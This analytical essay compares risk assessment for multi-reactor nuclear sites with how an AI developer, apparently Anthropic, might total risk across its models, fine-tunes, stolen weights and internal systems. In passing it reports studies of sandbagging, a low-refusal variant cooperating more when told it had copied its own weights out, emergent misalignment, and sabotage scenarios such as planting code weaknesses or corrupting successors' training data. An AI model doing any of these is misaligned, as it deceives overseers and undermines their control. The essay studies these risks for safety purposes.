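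Cooper and colleagues estimated the first two frequencies, and the other two follow from them. The site frequency is the sum of the two reactors' frequencies minus the overlap, or 1.25 + 1.25 − 0.13. All four frequencies are for years when the reactors are running.

Earthquakes account for 53 percent of the overlap, loss of service water for 25 percent and power cuts for 14 percent. When the weakest earthquakes damage one reactor's core, they also damage the other's in only about 6 percent of cases. That figure rises to about half for moderately strong earthquakes and to practically 100 percent for the strongest. The service water share may be too high, because the team assumed that certain pump failures always affect both reactors.

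Cooper and colleagues also tested whether a double accident does more harm than two single ones. They modelled 25 pairs of releases and compared each pair with the sum of its two releases modelled separately. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer in later years never exceeded the sum, because protective measures limit exposure. How well the evacuation goes makes little difference to this risk, since most of it comes from the later phase of an accident. Economic costs ranged from about half the sum to 30 percent above it.

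Early deaths from radiation were the main exception. In two of the pairs, both reactors released the same large amount of material at the same time. The risk of early death was 16 times the sum of the two separate risks in one pair and 36 times in the other, though still below 1 in 100,000 for a person living nearby. These deaths occur only above a certain dose, and two releases together can exceed it even if neither would alone. When one reactor released later than the other, the evacuation had usually begun early enough to keep people below that dose.

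The pools and the reactors could also need the same equipment and workers at once. *NRC-RES’ Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project* (Cooper, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an earthquake so strong that water sloshes and leaks out of the pools while both reactors lose power. Workers have about 10 hours to start refilling the pools and about 22 hours to start spraying water inside the containments. Both jobs need the same portable pumps, water tanks and operators. The team estimated that such an earthquake would cause radioactive releases from both reactors and the pools about 3 times in 100 million years.

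The NRC originally planned to estimate the total risk of the site. The team instead worked out the consequences of only a few joint accidents, as a proof of concept, and did not calculate a total. Cooper and colleagues explain that they lacked some of the inputs, such as the risk of accidents involving one reactor and both pools, and that they expected a total to provide no new insights. The second reason makes sense for engineers looking for weak points, but it is less convincing for a regulator or a neighbour who wants to know whether the whole site is safe enough, since neither can find that out from a list of joint accidents.

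### Six reactors in South Korea

At a site with two reactors, damage can occur in three combinations: the first alone, the second alone, or both. *Scoping Estimates of Multiunit Accident Risk* (Stutzke, 2014) lists seven for a site with three reactors. A site with six has 63, because each reactor is either damaged or not, which gives 2⁶ = 64 patterns, one of which has no damage. Six of the 63 combinations involve a single reactor, and the other 57 involve two or more.

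If the reactors are identical, analysts can group the 63 combinations by the number of damaged reactors, which leaves six cases. But an accident at each reactor can unfold in many ways. Cho and colleagues calculate that with 100 routes to core damage and 10 ways for each accident to continue, six reactors have about 10¹⁸ possible accident sequences. That is too many to examine, so they combined existing estimates of how often each number of reactors suffers core damage with a single-reactor model of what happens after the damage.

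They applied this to a site with six identical reactors, all running at full power. The table shows how many reactors suffer core damage when an event damages at least one.

| Cause | One reactor | Two to five | All six | Site frequency as a multiple of one reactor's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of cooling from the sea | 98% | 2% | about 0 | 5.9 |
| Loss of outside power | 92% | 8% | about 0 | 5.5 |
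| Earthquake | 49% | 41% | 11% | 2.5 |
| Tsunami | 42% | 3% | 56% | 1.6 |

The last column is calculated from the study's shares. For example, a tsunami that damages at least one reactor damages 3.9 of the six on average. The six reactors' individual frequencies therefore add up to 3.9 times the site frequency, so the site frequency is about 1.6 times (6 ÷ 3.9) one reactor's frequency.

A tsunami that rises above the ground on which the plant stands damages all six reactors, and a lower one nearly always damages just one. In earthquakes, the number of damaged reactors increases more gradually as the shaking gets stronger. The earthquake results assume a correlation of 0.3 between damage at different reactors, and a higher value would mean more damaged reactors per earthquake.

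Accidents at several reactors are also more likely to cause a large early release. The chance of such a release is 4.5 percent when an earthquake damages one core, but the chance of at least one is 81 percent when it damages all six. Part of the difference is that any of the six containments could fail. If each had an independent 30 percent chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 88 percent. The rest is because earthquakes strong enough to damage six cores also tend to break the equipment that seals the containments.

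Cho and colleagues assumed that a reactor with a severe accident has no physical effect on its neighbours. This excludes effects like those at Fukushima, where explosions hampered the work at Unit 2 and hydrogen reached Unit 4. Their results therefore probably understate how often an accident at one reactor would spread to others.

### Limits for a whole site

A site frequency is most useful if there is something to compare it with. In Canada, the CANDU Owners Group, an industry body whose members operate Canadian-designed reactors, proposed goals for whole sites in 2014. According to Kim and colleagues, the goals covered core damage, large releases, harm to health and severe disruption to society. An operator would add up the contributions from everything on the site and compare the totals with the goals. The group accepted that some risks can't be quantified, and recommended covering them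 in other ways, such as emergency procedures and portable equipment.

The Canadian regulator sponsored an international workshop on the subject in the same year. The experts there concluded that the hardest problem was arguably how to treat human actions and organisational dependencies. They also listed setting safety goals for whole sites as a challenge.

In the United States, NRC staff drafted a criterion for plants with many small reactors, such as NuScale's design with up to 12. It said applicants should systematically address the risk of accidents involving several reactors, but it set no number. VTT, a Finnish research centre, reported in 2017 that analysts had not yet settled on measures and criteria for sites with several reactors.

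A numerical risk limit for a whole site would raise a question that a per-reactor limit avoids, which is whether sites with more reactors should be allowed more total risk. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 per year for any site, each of six independent reactors would have to stay below about 1 in 60,000, while a single reactor at its own site could be six times as risky. An operator might consider this unfair, since the six reactors also produce six times as much electricity, but people living near the site would care more about the total risk.

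### Did per-reactor figures understate the risk of a site?

After Fukushima, it was natural to say that per-reactor figures had hidden the danger of large sites. Readers might have forgotten to multiply the figures by the number of reactors at a site, or the figures might have left out accidents at several reactors at once.

The second omission is smaller than it sounds. A per-reactor assessment does include an earthquake that destroys every reactor on the site, because the reactor under study is one of them. Stutzke showed that if the reactors are identical and harm is proportional to the number damaged, the total risk from site-wide events is exactly the per-reactor risk from those events multiplied by the number of reactors, however often they fail together. By the same principle, the expected number of failures among several AI systems is always the sum of their individual failure probabilities.

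An assessment of one reactor could miss accidents that start at another and spread. Stutzke derived an upper bound on the risk from such accidents of n² times the per-reactor risk, where n is the number of reactors. The bound is n² because an accident could start at any of the n reactors and damage at most n of them. For a site with six reactors, the bound is 36 times the per-reactor risk, but the true figure would come near it only if almost every accident spread to the whole site.

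Stutzke applied the formula to two American plants with two reactors each, using risk estimates from 1990. At Peach Bottom, earthquakes accounted for nearly all of the risk of early death, so the upper bound for the site was twice the per-reactor figure. At Surry, where accidents starting inside the plant made up a larger share of that risk, the upper bound was about 2.2 times the per-reactor figure.

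The NRC's later results for two reactors show the same pattern. Counting the second reactor raises the core damage frequency from 1.25 to 2.50 in 10,000 per year, and correcting for joint accidents lowers it to 2.37. The increase is almost ten times as large as the correction. The ratio may be even higher, because the 1.25 includes only events that can affect both reactors. The project's estimate for releases from one running reactor, from all hazards, is 1.6 in 10,000, which suggests that the comparison omits some accidents confined to one reactor.

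Joint accidents could still dominate if they did far more harm than single ones. At the NRC's frequencies, the extra harm from joint accidents would equal the effect of counting the second reactor only if a double accident did nearly 12 times the harm of a single one. For most kinds of harm that Cooper and colleagues modelled, the factor was about two or less. It exceeded 12 only for early deaths, in a few unusual cases.

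For the six Korean reactors, joint accidents matter more. In Cho and colleagues' model, earthquakes damage a given reactor nearly five times as often as faults inside the plant do. If those internal faults never spread to other reactors, the site's core damage frequency is about three times the figure for one reactor, rather than six. The expected number of damaged reactors is still six times as high, but a larger share of them are damaged in accidents that involve several at once. Cooper and colleagues warn that their finding of a small joint risk may not hold for sites with many reactors or more shared equipment.

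On these numbers, failing to multiply the risk per reactor by the number of reactors usually distorted estimates of a site's overall risk more than ignoring joint accidents did, especially for accidents that start with a fault or a power cut. Joint accidents matter more for the most extreme events and for emergency planning, because a site with crews and pumps for only one accident is badly prepared for three at once, even if that is rare.

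Neither study measured how much a damaged reactor adds to its neighbours' risk. The Korean study assumed no such effect, and the American site had few links between its reactors. Fukushima showed that the effect can be serious, but one disaster is too little evidence to estimate its usual size.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison with AI works best for shared dependencies. A developer's models may rely on the same safeguards and incident response staff, just as reactors can share water supplies and emergency crews. The American event reports suggest that the organisation itself can also be a shared source of failure. A wrong calculation affected every reactor on a site, and a mistaken assumption in a developer's testing procedure could likewise affect every model tested with it.

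The nuclear work also shows that a site-wide assessment can start from assessments of individual reactors. The NRC team reused its per-reactor results, looked for what the reactors had in common and did most of the core damage calculations in spreadsheets. Cooper and colleagues found the list of dependencies informative in itself. A developer could make such a list for its models without any reliable probabilities.

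Multiplying by the number of units, the step that mattered most for reactors, is harder to apply to AI models. Each reactor has its own core full of fuel and can have an accident whether or not the others are running. But a second AI model may mostly take over the first one's users, or be the same model under another name, so multiplying a typical per-model figure by the number of models could give a badly wrong total.

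Nuclear analysts also have much better data than AI developers. They know from decades of records how often pumps and generators fail, but they still had to choose generic coupling factors because failures that affect several reactors at once are rare. AI developers have neither individual failure rates nor coupling factors for catastrophes. A detailed model with invented inputs could look as rigorous as the NRC's while providing much less information.

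Reactors also stay where they were built, with a limited amount of fuel, and even the worst accident at a nuclear site involves a known number of reactors and spent fuel pools. By contrast, someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as their computers allow, and the developer can't shut those copies down. One theft could therefore add an unknown number of systems to the total.

Some AI risks also differ from reactor risks because they come from people who adapt. Attackers look for weaknesses that models share and may tell others about them, so the coupling between models can rise suddenly when someone discovers one. An earthquake is no more likely to strike a site because its reactors share a weakness. The NRC's project offers little help with deliberate attacks because its scope did not include security events.

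A study like the NRC's would also take too long for AI developers. The NRC's commissioners ordered the site study in 2011, and the draft results for the whole site appeared in 2025 and described the plant as it was in 2012. That delay is tolerable for reactors that run for decades with occasional modifications. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would need a much simpler assessment that they could repeat whenever their models or safeguards change.

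## Which systems belong in a developer's total

An AI developer listing its systems must first decide what counts as one entry, because it can change a model's safeguards overnight, give the same model to the public and to its own engineers, or let a thousand customers train their own versions. Nuclear analysts rarely have to argue about how many reactors are on a site.

### When two systems count as one

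Two systems could count as one if they have the same weights, the same safeguards, or the same uses and permissions (who may use the model, for what, and what it can access, such as a company's code). These tests often give different results.

Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one model in its system card. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the main difference is that Fable 5, the version for general use, doesn't respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The two share weights but have different safeguards, so whether they count as one system or two depends on which of these defines a system.

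A single model name can also cover two sets of safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, small models that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. This gap would not have appeared in a list of model names. If the list had also included each model's safeguards, this channel would have needed a separate entry, and its writer would have had to check whether the classifiers were running.

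Permissions vary just as much. In February 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training and security, sometimes without a human operator. Anthropic expected governments to give the model narrower permissions, but it could see much less of what the model did in government deployments.

| Pair | Weights | Safeguards | Uses and permissions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Same | Different | Different |
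| One Claude model, on public channels and on feedback platforms | Same | Different until April 2026 | Different |
| Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic and in a government | Same | Different monitoring | Different |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | Different | Same class | Similar |

How a developer should count systems depends on the threat. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share weights but have different safeguards. They count as one system for theft, because a thief takes the weights without the safeguards, but as two when the threat is someone seeking help with a weapon. For sabotage by the model itself, permissions matter most, so Opus 4.6 inside Anthropic should be counted separately from Opus 4.6 elsewhere. The safest approach is probably to start a new entry whenever the weights, safeguards or permissions differ, and then regroup the entries for each threat. A long list doesn't inflate the total as long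 as the developer divides a model's risk among its entries instead of giving each one the full figure.

Anthropic asks whether its argument for low risk still applies to each new model. The February report lists circumstances that would cast doubt on this, such as a model fine-tuned with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as its predecessor, or a high-stakes use in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does. The 2025 pilot report set similar conditions for applying its argument to a new model. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met them, so the argument for Opus 4 covered it too.

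This is a sensible way to decide when to write a new argument, but it doesn't determine which systems belong in the developer's total. If the argument for Opus 4 also holds for Opus 4.1, each model's risk is low, but the two together can still pose more risk than either alone.

### Anthropic's inventory of February 2026

An appendix to the February report sorts the models that Anthropic serves, inside and outside the company, into eight rows, which is unusually detailed for a public list of this kind. Anthropic calls its enhanced safeguards ASL-3 and its baseline safeguards ASL-2.

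| Row | Capability | Use | Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's best model; ASL-3 | Many users and purposes | Broadly, though not universally, reassuring |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Below Opus 4.6; ASL-3 | Many users and purposes | Broadly, though not universally, reassuring |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5; ASL-2 | Many users and purposes | Broadly, though not universally, reassuring |
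| Legacy models | Varies, all below Opus 4.6; some ASL-3 | Many users, though generally fewer than the newest models | Varies |
| Claude Gov | Presumably similar to the base models, of which Sonnet 4.5 is the best | People with security clearances, on classified networks; not monitored by Anthropic | Sonnet 4.5 version roughly in line with the ordinary model; others unknown |
| Other fine-tuned models | Presumably similar to the base models, of which Haiku 4.5 is the best | Limited | Not evaluated |
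| Internal models | Varies, none above Opus 4.6 | Research and narrow jobs such as producing training data | Most relevant one assessed |
| Small models for narrow purposes | Far below the main commercial models | Jobs such as detecting misuse | Not evaluated |

Anthropic knew most about the three current commercial models, each of which has its own system card. For models further down the table, it relied on their weakness or limited use. That is a reasonable argument about sabotage, the threat it compiled the notes for, because a weak model with few permissions can do little damage whatever its goals. The argument is less useful for estimating a total. Anthropic says that some categories contain a large number of models but doesn't say how many, so nobody outside the company can multiply even a rough per-model figure by the number of models in a category.

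A report that groups models can also leave some out. A separate list in the report has 19 entries going back to Claude 1 and doesn't show which models customers could still use. The table that assigns safeguard classes names only eight models and puts the rest in an ASL-2 row for models less capable than Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 are not among the eight, and they don't belong in the ASL-2 row, since Anthropic had been unwilling to rule out the need for ASL-3 for Opus 4. This is probably a drafting slip, but it means readers can't look up the safeguards for two fairly capable models.

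Small models matter more to a developer's total than their capabilities suggest. Some detect and prevent misuse of larger models, so a flaw in one of these classifiers could raise the risk from every model it protects. The total should count them both as systems and as common causes of risk across other models. The same applies to internal models that produce training data or score answers during training, because their mistakes can end up in several later models.

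By August, Model 2 had made the row for internal models out of date. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August edition, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. An argument that no internal model exceeds the best public one would no longer have worked.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a risk report must cover every publicly deployed model. It must cover an internal model only if the company determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. This rule would cover a model like Model 2. But if Anthropic ran ten internal models, each about as risky as one it had already covered, it would not have to include any of them, even though they could raise the total.

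### What brief tests of two variants found

Anthropic tested two variants that fitted its general argument least well. Both are lightly fine-tuned versions of commercial models, so Anthropic assumed that most of the earlier evidence, such as evidence about capabilities and behaviour during training, still applied. It ran only an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model probes the variant and another scores the conversations.

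The first variant was a Claude Opus model that refused fewer requests. Anthropic makes such a variant of each production model, mainly to measure dangerous abilities that the ordinary version would refuse to show. The exact version is slightly unclear, because the introduction to the tests refers to Opus 4.5 but the heading above the results refers to Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's main worry was that the model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on those tests, but the company found no clear evidence of this. The variant almost never refused a request, even when its instructions told it to. It was much more lenient when grading other models that had cooperated with harmful requests, and significantly more cooperative when the instructions described it as having already copied its own weights out of Anthropic. Measures of deception, self-preservation and intent to sabotage rose modestly but stayed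 within the very low range of recent models.

The Claude Gov variant, based on Sonnet 4.5, showed little or no change in deception and sabotage. It cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse, including some where Anthropic had not meant to reduce refusals. Anthropic said this might be relevant to misuse but not to sabotage, and saw no specific reason for concern about sabotage.

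On this evidence, Claude Gov could inherit Sonnet 4.5's rating for sabotage but could not safely inherit its rating for misuse, although Claude Gov's users all have security clearances, which separately lowers the misuse risk. Anthropic nevertheless gives every derivative the same safeguard class as its base model. That class depends mainly on capability, which light fine-tuning to reduce refusals changes least, whereas residual risk also depends on whether the model refuses.

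### When a fine-tune can inherit a rating

For sabotage risk, Anthropic expects nearly all new models to need a fresh audit before wide use, because a little fine-tuning can change alignment a lot. The exception is a small "patch" to a model it has already evaluated. The patch must use less than 5 percent of that model's fine-tuning compute, and Anthropic must have good reason to expect no substantial change in behaviour.

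Research on other companies' models mostly supports this caution. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier work in which training on harmless, general-purpose data partly removed a model's safeguards. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have found the same effect in several families of open models. They argue that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure the damage, because it is in the fine-tuned model, not the base model.

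How much fine-tuning changes a model's safety is hard to predict, even for one base model and one subject. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares two medical fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The base model gave unsafe responses to 1.6 percent of high-risk medical queries, compared with 61.2 percent for one fine-tune and 4.8 percent for the other.

Some of the apparent loss of safety after fine-tuning may be a measurement error. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts incoherently, and that automated judges are unreliable on such answers. Their conclusions about the effect of fine-tuning changed with the choice of benchmark and judge. This is a reason to distrust exact percentages, but it hardly justifies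 assuming that fine-tuning had no effect on safety.

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models became misaligned in both training runs. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the gain on the task.

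These results are less reassuring for frontier developers than for others, because the two models consistently affected were among the largest, at 235 and 671 billion parameters. The training used only 5,400 examples, almost certainly far less than 5 percent of the fine-tuning those models had already had, so a limit on compute alone would have exempted the retrained models. Anthropic's exception must therefore rely mostly on its other condition for protection, a good reason to expect no change, and such reasons are hard to find. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalises so broadly.

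A fine-tune can usually inherit the base model's capability rating as a starting point, unless the new training data teaches a dangerous skill. It can also inherit safeguards that sit outside the model, such as classifiers, if they run on its traffic. A rating that depends on refusals or alignment shouldn't carry over without at least a short test.

By this standard, inheritance is weakest for the other fine-tuned models in Anthropic's inventory. The most capable of them are based on Haiku 4.5, so they inherit ASL-2, which relies partly on training the model to be harmless, and later fine-tuning tends to erode that training. The case that these models pose a low risk then rests on Haiku 4.5's limited capabilities and on how little people use them. Both may be good reasons, but neither would hold if Anthropic let customers fine-tune its most capable model on a large scale.

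### Hard cases

Some systems are hard to place even with a good inventory. The table shows what the original model's developer can usually do about each.

| Case | Observe it? | Control it? | Estimate its risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unannounced update | Yes | Yes | Yes, by testing again |
| Customer's fine-tune, hosted by the developer | Mostly | Yes | Roughly, from a sample |
| Downloadable weights | Very little | No | Only as a worst case |
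| Stolen weights | Only if it detects the theft | Only before the theft | Very roughly |
| Retired model | Yes | Yes, but not what it did earlier | Mostly |
| Rival's model trained on its outputs | Partly | Partly | Roughly, by imitating the rival |
| Team of copies | Yes, on its own computers | Yes, on its own computers | Poorly |

A developer can change a model's weights or safeguards without renaming the model, and may not announce the change. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic revised the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to explain that some concerns applied to an earlier version of their safeguards. An update usually replaces an entry in the total instead of adding one. If the developer keeps using the old figure, the total will be too high when the update reduced the risk and too low when it increased it. Many small updates can also add up to a large one. Read strictly, Anthropic's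 exception for patches prevents this, because it applies only to a version that the company has evaluated.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that a developer can detect misuse and withdraw access when it hosts a customer's fine-tune. Testing thousands of fine-tunes one by one may be too expensive, but the developer could test a random sample. If it tested 60 and found none with badly weakened refusals, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of all the fine-tunes had the problem. It would also need to test the most heavily used ones separately, since a random sample could easily miss them. Leaving all the fine-tunes out of the total probably makes little difference while their use is small, but they are the systems whose refusals are most likely to have changed.

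Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't count the systems that people build from them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and the types it examined included models whose refusals had been deliberately removed. People can also merge models from different developers, which *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns makes it hard to trace an unsafe behaviour to its source. A merged model would belong in both developers' totals, so adding the two totals would count it twice.

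Testing the original model provides only weak evidence about its derivatives. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing are enough to remove a model's safety training. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a notice for open-weight models stating that their safety properties do not automatically transfer to derivatives.

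The most practical solution is to enter the published weights once, as a system with no safeguards, and estimate what a capable attacker could do after fine-tuning them. Giving each of 2,700 derivatives its own figure would count the same attackers repeatedly. Rating only the official version could badly understate the total, because it is the version a serious attacker is least likely to use.

Models with published weights also stay in the total, because a developer can't suspend access to files that thousands of people have already downloaded. By contrast, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice quoted in Willison (2026). The risk from an old release may still shrink as attackers move to better models, including those of other companies.

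**Stolen weights.** The inventory has no row for stolen models, which is reasonable as long as none have been stolen, but a forward-looking total should include the chance of theft. If the chance of a theft in a given year were 1 in 100, and the chance that the thief then caused a catastrophe were also 1 in 100, theft would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly total.

Anthropic designs its ASL-3 security to protect against most non-state attackers. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders. A security standard can honestly set these limits, but a risk total that left out the same attackers would omit the ones most likely to succeed.

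A **retired model** may have been removed from a menu, made unavailable to everyone, or had its weights deleted. If software developers can still use it, it stays in the total, counted at its remaining level of use. If nobody can use it but the weights still exist, they could be stolen, though leaving the model out of the total should matter little if newer models are more attractive to steal.

Deleting a model's weights doesn't undo what the model did earlier. Anthropic's sabotage scenarios include a model that plants hidden weaknesses in code or corrupts the training data of its successors. Either could cause a catastrophe years after the model is retired. A developer needs a rule for counting such delayed harm, such as assigning it to the year of the catastrophe. Without one, its yearly total could drop when it retires a model, even though the danger hasn't changed.

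If a rival trains a model on the outputs of a developer's model, the new model belongs in the rival's total, because the first developer neither runs it nor released it. It also fails all three tests for being the same model, since its weights, safeguards and uses are different. But the first developer's model may have supplied some of the dangerous ability, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite evidence that misalignment can also spread through distillation. Excluding the rival's model from the first developer's total keeps different companies' totals comparable but leaves out a real effect of the first developer's decisions, so a separate note on this risk would help.

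The first developer can measure part of the effect by trying to copy its own model as a rival would. For its August risk report, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its own service to test its defences against copying. The defences clearly reduced the models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

A hundred copies of one model working as a team, with the same safeguards and permissions, are one system by every test above. Their combined risk may still differ from that of a hundred copies working alone, because they can check each other's work or pass on each other's mistakes. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how bad behaviour could spread between copies while they are in use, such as through a shared memory. According to the paper, companies have not explicitly discussed this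 risk for particular deployments, except in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos. Anthropic did touch on self-spreading misalignment in government use in its February report, and judged it very limited.

Adding an entry for every copy of a model makes little sense, since a busy service may start and stop thousands of them in an hour. But a team of copies that shares a memory or a long-running task should have its own entry, and the developer should test it as a team. Otherwise the total will leave out risks from what the copies can do only together.

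## Anthropic's company-wide risk reports

Anthropic's pilot risk report, published in October 2025, assessed one model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described its February 2026 report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, and that August it defined the risk from misaligned models as a sum. Whether any of these reports gives a total for all of Anthropic's models depends on how Anthropic extends its findings from the few models it studied closely to the rest.

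### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not quite negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic wrote the report as practice, before its policy required risk reports.

Anthropic left out most of what it had learned about Opus 4 since its release so that the argument could be reused for later models. A new model has no record of use at release, so an argument that relied on one would not apply to it. The omission weakened the pilot's argument about Opus 4 itself, because months of real use are good evidence of how a model behaves.

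Opus 4.1 met the pilot's conditions for later models. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not, so the argument left out two of the company's newest models, both of which Anthropic had released before it published the pilot. Nobody could therefore infer Sonnet 4.5's risk, high or low, from the argument about Opus 4.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) treats the claim as covering Opus 4 and 4.1, used inside and outside the company, and future models that meet the conditions. This is narrower than the announcement's phrase "our deployed models".

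### What the policy requires

Anthropic has had to publish risk reports since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, requires it to publish three kinds of risk analysis.

| Analysis | When it is due | Models it must cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk report | Every three to six months | All public models, plus internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in an earlier report |
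| Separate analysis of a public model | On release, if the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public | That model |
| Separate analysis of an internal model | Within 30 days of finding that its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of every model analysed in public | That model |

The policy requires risk reports to include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For other internal models, the company decides whether the extra risk is significant enough to include them.

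Anthropic decides whether a new model needs a separate analysis by comparing it with the most capable or riskiest one so far. Suppose Anthropic released five models in one spring, each about as capable as its current best. None of them would need a separate analysis, even if together they attracted many new users and raised the portfolio total. The next regular report would have to cover all five, but it might be six months away.

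The policy's rules on content also mix per-model and company-wide assessment. Anthropic has to assess each covered model, although it can group similar ones if it justifies the grouping. It also has to give an overall risk assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. That comparison requires the total risk from all the company's models, because the benefits come from all of them together. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test", based on its belief that the risk was low for each of four threats.

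### The four ratings

The table shows the February and August ratings side by side. The August ratings come from *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog rud.is.

| Threat | Models examined most closely in February | February rating | August rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage by a model (in August, misalignment in high-stakes settings) | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Low |
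| Automated research | Opus 4.6 | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible | Higher than in February, but not above low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Sources disagree about whether the rating for automated research changed. According to rud.is, it "stays at" low, with less conviction than before, but Anthropic's February table lists it as very low. Anthropic may have changed the label when it revised the February report, or rud.is may have missed the difference.

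For known weapons, Anthropic examined two models because it had two classes of safeguards. Sonnet 4 had noticeably less knowledge of biology and chemistry than Opus 4.6, but it had only the baseline protections, so it could have been riskier. For the other three threats, Anthropic focused on its most capable model.

Models other than Opus 4.6 got little space. About three of the sabotage chapter's roughly 45 pages deal with them. In the five-page chapter on automated research, the part on other models shares a page with four other headings. The company's overall risk assessment and its weighing of risks against benefits take up less than a page.

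The sabotage chapter also closely follows Anthropic's earlier *Sabotage Risk Report* on a single model, Opus 4.6. The two have the same main claims in the same order, often under identical headings. Anthropic extended the argument to the whole company mostly by adding a few pages on its other models.

### From the featured model to all models

Anthropic's reasoning in February can be set out in three steps:

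1. The featured model, Opus 4.6, poses at most a very low risk. Call this limit r.
2. Every other model is less capable or has narrower uses, so each of them also poses at most r.
3. The risk from all of Anthropic's models is therefore very low.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two, which limit each model's risk to r. The total risk from n models can be as high as n × r. If r were 1 in 10,000 a year, and all 19 models on Anthropic's February list were still in service and as risky as Opus 4.6, the total could reach 19 in 10,000 a year.

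One extra premise that would close the gap is that risk falls quickly from each model to the next older one. If every model had at most half the risk of its successor, the total would stay below 2 in 10,000 however long the list was, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never reaches 2. More generally, if each model has at most a fraction q of its successor's risk, then

total ≤ r ÷ (1 − q)

With q at 0.5 the ceiling is twice the featured model's risk, and with q at 0.9 it is ten times.

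A steep fall is quite plausible for sabotage inside Anthropic, where staff mostly used Opus 4.6. It is less plausible for weapons, because attackers can choose an older model with weaker safeguards. The formula also doesn't fit customised versions, which are not successors of one another, so a hundred fine-tunes of the same base model might all be about equally risky.

The total would also be r if the risks overlapped completely, meaning that Opus 4.6 would have contributed anyway to every catastrophe that an older model could contribute to. This might be roughly true of two models with the same safeguards, but it is hard to believe of Sonnet 4, which lacked Opus 4.6's filters.

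For each threat, Anthropic also assessed the marginal risk and the risk that the whole industry would pose if every developer had similar models and practices. A company's portfolio total can't be lower than its marginal risk or higher than the risk from an industry that includes it. A well-supported rating of "very low" for the whole industry would therefore put an upper limit on Anthropic's total. But most of the evidence for the industry-wide rating was again evidence about Opus 4.6, so it has the same gap.

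The gap matters more for weapons than for sabotage. Opus 4.6 probably did account for most of the sabotage risk, but with weapons, the riskiest way to gain access to the company's models need not involve the best one.

### A sum over two models

Anthropic's second company-wide report, published on 14 August 2026, covered Mythos 5 and the internal Model 2. This time, Anthropic defined misalignment risk as the expected total catastrophic harm, after safeguards, from misaligned computations by the covered models.

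Under the definition thezvi quotes, a computation is misaligned if it can influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood the computation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). A computation can meet this definition even if nobody can observe it.

With this definition, the risks from different models add up automatically. If Anthropic starts using Model 2, Model 2's misaligned computations raise the total even if they are less harmful on average than Mythos 5's. Under the featured-model approach, adding a second model that is no worse than the first leaves the result unchanged.

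Anthropic split the total into parts:

total = harm through eight listed pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from engineered misalignment

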